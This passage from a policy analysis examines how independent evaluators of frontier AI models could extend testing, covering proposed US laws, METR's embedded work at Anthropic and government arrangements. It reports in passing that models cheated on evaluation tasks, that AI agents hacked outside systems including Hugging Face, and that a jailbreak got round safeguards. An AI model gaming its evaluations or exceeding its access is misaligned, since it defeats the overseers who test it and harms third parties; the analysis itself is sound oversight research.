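An IVO could ask the developer for access to unredacted documents, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The developer would have to provide it promptly, and could impose only reasonable security and confidentiality rules, narrowly tailored to protect its business secrets. A developer that refused could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. An IVO could therefore demand the records behind the kind of assurances that METR has had to take on trust.

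The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. Each report would have to describe any material limits on scope, access or information. The IVO would send it to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay the government's access to the final version.

Suppose the developer receives a report on 1 March. By 15 March, 14 days later, it must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March, to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish the report with limited redactions.

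If new information or a change in the model invalidates an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has another seven to judge the reply. The developer can keep selling and using the model throughout.

The closest power to an override is the Under Secretary's authority to order an ad hoc assessment at any time. The Under Secretary could use it to reproduce or validate findings, to check that corrections had worked, or to monitor a significant change in risk, such as after a safety incident or a substantial modification to a model. Those grounds would cover most good reasons for extending a test. If METR had worked under this system when its tasks failed on GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have asked the Under Secretary to order a new assessment with better tasks.

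However, the bill gives the IVO no formal right to apply for an ad hoc assessment, and it sets no time limit or budget for one. The developer would presumably pay, since it must "obtain" the assessment. The IVO's ordinary fee and computing budget would depend on its contract with the developer, unless the Under Secretary's rules on minimum requirements covered them. An IVO could therefore insist on seeing a company's records and still lack the money or computing for another month of experiments.

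If an IVO concluded that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger were too close to wait.

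A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. Except on constitutional claims, courts could review the order only once it was final, so a suspension could take effect without a judge's prior approval, which Anthropic's draft bill would require.

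The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder for officials to improvise with export controls, as the administration did in June, at least when they cited such a risk.

The July bill has no release gate. A developer could launch a model the day after a six-monthly report, when the next scheduled report would be half a year away. A developer releasing models at Anthropic's recent pace might launch a second one in the meantime. The IVO could report more often, and would have to correct any finding that a new model had made invalid. But unfinished tests alone would not show that a catastrophe was imminent, so a developer could still launch before the IVO finished them.

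### Three state laws

Three states passed laws on private verification or auditing in 2026. The table follows the account by Kalkar and colleagues, who mention no power to extend an assessment in any of these laws.

| Law | Mandatory or voluntary | Who designates the verifiers | Power over scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Government Operations Agency | None mentioned |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five | State sets the risk standards |
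| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory yearly audit for large frontier developers, from 2028 | No body specified | Law sets the subject, catastrophic risk |

California and Connecticut have public control over who may be a verifier, but they don't require developers to hire one. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor who is competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but it names no body to approve auditors in advance. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire a publicly licensed verifier.

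Voluntary schemes need to give companies a reason to take part. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This encourages companies to seek verification, but also to prefer a verifier who is likely to approve them. A verifier in a voluntary scheme would have little leverage to extend a difficult test, because the company could withdraw.

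Under the new floor in the revised FRONTIER Act, a state could probably add a power to extend audits or delay releases, since such a law would be more protective. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, named Illinois's law as a target of the original clause. Comparing whole laws would be harder. Illinois requires one audit a year and the FRONTIER Act two assessments, but they may cover different companies and impose different requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the unsettled question of who would decide which law protects people more.

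### Changing the plan during a test

The FRONTIER Act does not specify what an IVO should do when it discovers partway through its work that the agreed plan is too small. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for this in their November 2026 paper.

Before testing begins, the independent verification organization (IVO) would record a plan that states the question, the system version, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The plan would also state what information the IVO needs and for how long. A separate oversight body, which also licenses IVOs, would check that these requests for information were proportionate to the risk.

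If the IVO later needed more, it would log the request with its reasons, timing and effect on the assessment. The oversight body would review any resulting change to the scope, budget or decision criteria. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an independent arbitration authority would make a final, legally binding decision. Kalkar and colleagues borrow part of this from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms ask to amend a data request if they offer another way of meeting it.

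The IVO could change its plan if it justified and documented the changes, but its report would have to separate the results of planned tests from anything it found by exploring further. Readers could then tell whether the IVO had looked for a particular danger from the start or had come across it after trying many things.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this might work. When cheating made the main measurement unusable, METR would have logged a request for harder or cheat-proof tasks, with an estimate of the time and cost, for the oversight body to review. OpenAI could have offered an alternative, such as more of its own benchmark results, and the arbitrators would have decided whether that was enough. METR could have explained its doubts without having to reach an overall conclusion.

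Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a company can't improve its chances by withholding information. An auditor who lacks adequate records and must choose between pass and fail has to guess. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside contractor for data, impeded later audits by failing to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely records.

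After the report, the company could make corrections or dispute the findings. The IVO would retest the corrections and check that they had not caused new problems. A panel of other IVOs would handle technical disputes, using money from a reserve in a common fund.

This is the most detailed answer yet to what should happen when a test turns out to be too small, and it puts the decision about more testing outside the developer. But Kalkar and colleagues give no time limits for the steps, and a developer with a launch date would want them. A finding of insufficient evidence would also need a legal consequence. Under the MONITOR Act, the authority could respond by withholding approval, but under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would report its uncertainty and the model could still go on sale.

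### A shortage of qualified firms

Kalkar and colleagues report the results of a 2026 survey about IVOs by Smith, McKenzie and Jones. Respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. They thought IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight fell short. For catching real harms, they rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone. IVOs have almost no track record, so these ratings are informed guesses about how they will perform. Still, the support for a mixture fits the FRONTIER Act, which combines private verifiers with emergency powers for the government, better than it fits a purely private system.

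The expertise that respondents valued is scarce. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier companies' employees and contractors. They cite researchers who found much "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, which share networks and have similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Even evaluators with no financial tie to a developer might therefore overlook the same problems as its staff.

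The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, which could make the pool even smaller. A strict rule against former employees would exclude people like Barnes, who worked for developers before founding METR, while a loose rule would admit many who share the companies' outlook.

The shortage matters less because there are only about five frontier labs to cover, so five or six good teams might be enough. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result. Large consultancies may also enter the market. Anthropic has already worked with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, although Accenture might fail a test of independence because of that work.

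But a market with about five customers and five suppliers would not be very competitive. Each IVO might depend on one developer for most of its income. The Under Secretary would also hesitate to revoke a licence if no other firm could take over the work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. The duty to hire an IVO would never begin if none with spare capacity got a licence.

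### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Under the July bill, each developer would choose its own licensed IVO. An IVO known for long tests and unfavourable reports might lose clients to one that finished quickly. The bill neither bars developers from replacing an IVO after a bad report nor requires them to change IVOs after a number of years. The Under Secretary's rules on conflicts of interest might add some protection.

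Kalkar and colleagues would instead take the choice and payment of verifiers away from the developer by having a third party distribute money from a pooled fund. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the licence, which an IVO would lose, along with all its clients, if it approved inadequate safeguards. Because the bill also shields IVOs from most lawsuits, losing the licence would be the main penalty for poor work.

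The threat is serious only if someone discovers the mistake. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could approve weak safeguards for years without any harm exposing the mistake. Developers would learn much sooner which IVOs were easy to satisfy.

Ad hoc assessments could close some of this gap. The Under Secretary may order "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO from the one the developer hired. A second team could repeat the tests, and an IVO that expected this would have more reason to be careful. But the bill requires no routine second assessments. The Under Secretary would have to suspect a problem, or choose to check IVOs at random, and would need enough technical staff to understand the results.

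## The case for evaluators who work by agreement with developers

Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, the largest developers might not need a licensed verifier until July 2028. Some of them already let outsiders study their internal data, and Anthropic has given one team of evaluators office space. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", so companies should set standards together in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still proposes a law that would cover embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

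### What developers already show outsiders

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study of how likely the AI agents they use internally were to act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided measurements from several stages of training, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones and interviews with its researchers. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

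In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

A law could compel a company to hand over the same files, and the FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to any information reasonably necessary for its work. But an evaluator has to know a file exists before asking for it, and a company under compulsion has reason to read each request narrowly. Researchers who talk to evaluators as colleagues may mention a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. This is the best reason to think evaluators can learn more by agreement than they soon could under a statute, although their access depends on the company's continued willingness.

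Agreements are also easier to revise than laws. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. If Congress set these details in law now, it would have very little experience to draw on. A year of trial agreements would show which kinds of access evaluators use and which restrictions hinder their work.

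### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his first essay on the subject. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access, whether or not its rivals did the same, and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei had become more worried after a test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face.

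Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said his company would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but did not outline a policy of his own, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports.

Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards and look for signs of models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture may also evaluate other developers, and Anthropic may use other evaluators (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*).

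Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that, to be independent, organisations that provide embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on what the evaluators find (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). A large consultancy such as Accenture, which earns money by helping clients use AI, may find it hard to meet the condition about other business.

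METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### Who may publish the findings

The companies' promises did not settle who would control the evaluators' reports. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same information can be both commercially valuable and essential for judging a model's risks. On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

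Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and usually cannot see model architecture, because they may also work for Anthropic's competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review. METR must keep the team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

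Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026)). Other evaluators have weaker rights.

| Level | Evaluator named in October 2026 | Access | Right to publish |
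|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None | More information | No approval needed, subject to redactions that the evaluator may challenge |
| Third | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR's study of research speed shows why the redaction rules matter. The study was separate from the embedded team's work, and its looser rules let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, according to the summary reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

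Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions. He added that "we redacted a lot", because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That worry is reasonable, but a company that may redact any non-public fact can remove the reasons to believe an evaluator's conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. The narrower redaction categories in the embedded team's terms should help, though they may still cover the most important evidence in a report on how Anthropic trains its models.

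The team's small size is another limit. Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the scheme, since large banks get whole teams and rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also work for a regulator with legal powers, which METR lacks. METR's staff are at least more independent than the aircraft makers' employees who certify designs on the regulator's behalf.

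### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on three ways its models might cause a catastrophe. They might act against human intentions in high-stakes settings, speed up AI research dangerously, or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October.

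Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

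METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This strongly supports access by agreement, since the published report alone would have given too favourable a view.

The review also shows the limits of this kind of access. If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, the finding will stop being true as they improve. When METR published the review, it was still studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It also could not determine whether better tests would have revealed a greater danger. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared.

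METR had no known right to demand the missing tests. In this kind of review, the developer writes the argument and supplies the evidence, and the outsider comments on both. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, commits the company only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full outside reviews of its risk reports.

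Criticism from a reviewer with no power over a developer can still lead to changes. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report, it published two versions of its review in May, one covering the original text and the other covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR promised another update if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Anthropic revised its argument in response to METR, but revising a document would have cost the company much less than delaying a launch.

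### The White House's voluntary arrangements

The US government also relies on agreement. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

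An earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). The order sets only a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. It contains no procedure for extending the review, and it states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

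Officials had 60 days to design the detailed framework. By 27 July they had sent a draft to the frontier companies for comment but had not made it public (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether government testers may ask for more time or what happens if they do.

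The one-page accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September is broader and describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

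The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). A White House task force has set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. That deadline does not determine how long the auditors may test or whether a launch must wait for their results.

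The White House may respond to a developer's refusal by using powers unrelated to testing. In June, senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models from everyone. The administration then imposed export controls. Anthropic could not block foreign users selectively in real time, so it cut off access worldwide (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

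White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. When the government lifted the controls, the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reconsider. OpenAI had not planned to restrict GPT-5.6 but did so in late June at the White House's request.

OpenAI's compliance is hard to call voluntary, given what had just happened to Anthropic. The threat of export controls gives the government real influence over releases, but it does not give evaluators a right to more testing. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to ...".

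### Contract terms that would give an evaluator an override

A developer could agree by contract to much of what the bills in Congress would impose. The terms Anthropic has announced for METR cover access and publication, not launch dates, so METR can report that testing was too short but cannot extend it.

Another Anthropic arrangement comes closer. In September the company asked METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which its models had hacked into outside systems. According to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an opinion article hostile to METR, the work could continue for "as much time as it deems necessary". If "it" means METR, METR can extend the investigation without Anthropic's consent, but if "it" means Anthropic, METR can continue only if invited. In either case the incidents had already happened, so an extension would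 not delay a launch.

For a test before release, the contract would first need a notice period that starts when the evaluator receives the final version of the model. METR learned on 11 November 2025 that it had the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI released the model a week later. With a notice period of 20 business days, the earliest launch date would have been about 9 December. The period, or part of it, should also restart if the developer changes the model or finds a bug that affects the tests.

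The evaluator would then need a right to extend the period by giving written reasons, and the developer would have to promise not to release the model, or use it internally, until the extension ends. Few companies would sign such a promise with no upper limit on the delay. A contract might allow one or two extensions of fixed length and send any further dispute to an arbitrator, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for IVOs.

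Money for extra testing has to be available in advance, because a developer that must approve each new expense can stop an extension by refusing to pay. The developer could deposit an agreed amount with a third party, and the evaluator could draw on it without the developer's approval. METR accepts no fees, so a developer working with it might instead deposit computing time and model use.

METR would need one more publication right, the right to report immediately when a developer refuses its request for more time or access. Customers, journalists and legislators would then hear of the refusal before the launch.

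Enforcement would still be difficult. A court that finds a breach of contract normally compensates the party that sued for its own losses, and an evaluator loses little when a model launches early, while the public bears the risk. The contract would therefore have to let the evaluator seek an emergency court order against the release, or set damages in advance that are large enough to matter to a company that can invest $1 billion in evaluation. METR would also need the money and the will to sue a company whose cooperation it depends on.

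Some developers might accept such terms to reassure the public and attract staff. Amodei says that Anthropic's safety practices help it to recruit, and that rivals adopt a practice after losing candidates over it. Yet a company that signed alone could fall weeks behind a competitor that had not. If all the companies agreed on the same delays, they might violate competition law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support.

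### When the developer refuses

Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation today relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government, according to Ticong, but did not stop the launch.

An embedded evaluator's finding might have more effect if the developer's own rules attached consequences to it. After METR's study of research speed, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. The company therefore decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it can change the policy at any time.

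An embedded team that resigned in protest would give up more than Apollo did by declining to assess Opus 4.6, because it would lose access to the next model as well as the current one. The developer could also choose the team's replacement.

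## The case for fixing deadlines, costs and powers in advance

An evaluator who can only resign has little influence over a launch, but one who can always require another test can delay it indefinitely without ever concluding that the model is dangerous. No amount of testing proves a model safe, so there is always something left to test. A developer can appeal against a refusal, but a court has much less to review when the evaluator has only postponed the decision. US courts can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but a model might be out of date before a judge ruled, given that Anthropic released four major models in less than a year.

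Many people who make this argument accept that outsiders should test frontier models. They want the law to set in advance how long a test may last, what the developer must pay for, and what the government may do with the result.

### What open-ended testing costs

Customers lose out when a useful model arrives late. After the US restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, the British government began to study how losing American models would affect its economy, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The concern was that even brief delays could lower productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled attacks. According to DW, Washington let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 before it lifted the restrictions, which suggests that officials saw harm in keeping the model from defenders. A late launch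 is less disruptive than the June order, though, because the order took away models that customers were already using.

Long searches also produce false alarms. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 50 tests it is 92%. An evaluator who may continue until a test flags something will eventually have grounds to object to almost any model. If the test plan fixes the number of tests, the evaluator can set a stricter standard for each one and keep the overall false alarm rate low.

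This argument works best for ambiguous results, such as a score slightly above a danger threshold, and is much weaker when a test demonstrates the danger directly. If a model writes a working cyberattack in the fiftieth test, it has that ability regardless of how long the evaluator spent looking for it.

### Small developers and scarce assessors

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said in August that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected it to "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and to handicap the US against China. Sacks has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since at least October 2025, when The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* covered the dispute. He means that the company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it can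 meet easily and its rivals cannot. Vice President JD Vance had suggested something similar in Paris in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The opinion newsletter amuseonx explains how this could happen without a conspiracy. Its author imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and a rejected engineer never learns why. The shortage of inspectors would work like a ban on new bridges. The author cites Joshua Levine of the libertarian Cato Institute, who wrote in June 2025 that auditing procedures are natural places for capture, and the conservative Heritage Foundation, which fears a centralised partnership between government and a few frontier firms.

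Compliance is largely a fixed cost, so it weighs more on smaller companies. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. An extra $10 million of testing would cost it about 0.015% of that, but would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 2%. Delay could hurt the smaller company even more, because its investors and engineers might leave while it waited.

Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, mostly by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. The newsletter's author concedes that the FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest developers to hire an IVO, so a startup with a dozen engineers would not have to. The barrier would affect companies about to cross the threshold. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology thinks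 the audit and evaluation duties in one such proposal would work as a "tollbooth" there. Whether the rules protected today's leaders would depend on which companies they covered and where the threshold was set.

Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety, labour and liability rules, although big chains probably find those rules easier to follow. But a city can train more food inspectors fairly quickly, while qualified AI evaluators are scarce. The comparison is less reassuring because developers can't be sure of booking one.

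The newsletter suggests several remedies that don't depend on a hard deadline. Congress could make assessors publish their waiting times, set qualifications that a new evaluator with a different method could meet, and require written reasons for rejections. It could also let a developer take valid evidence from one evaluator to another, so that changing firms would not mean repeating a year's work. Because this would also make it easier to leave an evaluator who asked hard questions, the newsletter suggests requiring disclosure of conflicts of interest and testing the assessors regularly.

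### Default release in OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the framework on which Khan based her criticism, on 2 June 2026, and her clause-by-clause markup followed on 18 June. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once the agency had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to launch. OpenAI also opposes any blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

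OpenAI proposes that CAISI be required to finish testing "within a defined statutory timeline", but doesn't say how long that should be. If the agency ran late because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", "developers should be permitted to deploy without penalty". This default release gives a company a date it can plan around and puts pressure on the government to hire enough staff.

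The clause makes no exception for delays that the developer causes. A company could answer questions slowly, send a new version of the model halfway through, and still launch on the due date. METR had to wait for answers, a final checkpoint and news of a bug during its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and under this clause that waiting would have counted toward the deadline.

Under the blueprint, even a finished evaluation could not stop a launch. In a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Hashim noted that OpenAI leaves it unclear what should happen if tests suggest a model is too dangerous to deploy. A missed deadline would therefore deprive the public of the findings, but it would not take away a government veto, since the blueprint doesn't provide one.

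Khan accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and a release. But she objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Liability would come too late for a catastrophe. She proposes either funding CAISI in line with the number of evaluations it must do, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

Another clause might give developers a reason to let CAISI finish its evaluation. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A company that launched by default could then lose government customers until its evaluation was complete, although OpenAI doesn't say whether an unfinished evaluation would count. Khan considers purchasing rules among the more enforceable parts of the blueprint, but they depend on evaluation standards that nobody has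 written.

Definitions are a problem for anyone who wants to fix rules in advance. Several of OpenAI's clauses depend on "severe risk", a term it never defines. Khan's warning is based on a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

### Anthropic's draft bill

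Developers also want limits on the government's power to stop a model, and Anthropic has particular reason to. DW reports that the Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions, which it can reimpose, after the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The government's unpublished testing framework is voluntary in name only, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. But the free-market American Action Forum also wrote, in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, that the lack of a clear statute leaves governments and developers uncertain.

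The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October would replace some of that discretion with a court hearing. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public.

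Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Hashim writes that they could certify themselves. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to CNA, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, but he expects unlicensed auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of stopping a model but not the harm of letting it run. The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would leave the public less protected than existing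 law does. Purser of AVERI wants any federal law that overrides the states to be able to evolve, but the draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

The $1 billion damage threshold is also very high. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would not have met it, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and Baker Botts knows of no disclosed incident that has.

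Bullock also gave the best defence of the draft. In comments that thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the emergency and rule-making powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse those powers most easily. That is a good reason to involve a judge, but it does not explain why evaluators should need no licence or why the judge should hear about only one kind of harm.

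Anthony Cimino, who runs federal affairs at Anthropic, replied on 18 October. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but thought the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He conceded that the standard of proof must not be so high that "the power never gets used when it's needed". Anthropic had taken the damage thresholds from California law and would reconsider them. It would make its language on state laws more precise, so that states could still set standards for evaluators. It was also working on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. Cimino said the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use, which even thezvi called a big improvement.

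CNA reports that the draft would bar any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. That seems to conflict with Cimino's statement that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the draft would not stop the administration from repeating the June suspension, the abuse that best justifies it.

Sacks criticized the draft from the other side, saying its lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. The company had not presented a final version by 22 October, according to the Russian article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

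Anthropic's earlier proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), dealt with rushed testing more directly. It suggested that an agency could act when an evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access to conduct a high-integrity evaluation". The agency could seek fines, or bar the developer from deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation. To limit the agency's discretion, Anthropic offered the option of letting it act only on a short list of violations, rather than on its own view of the risk. Emergency measures could lapse unless a court upheld them.

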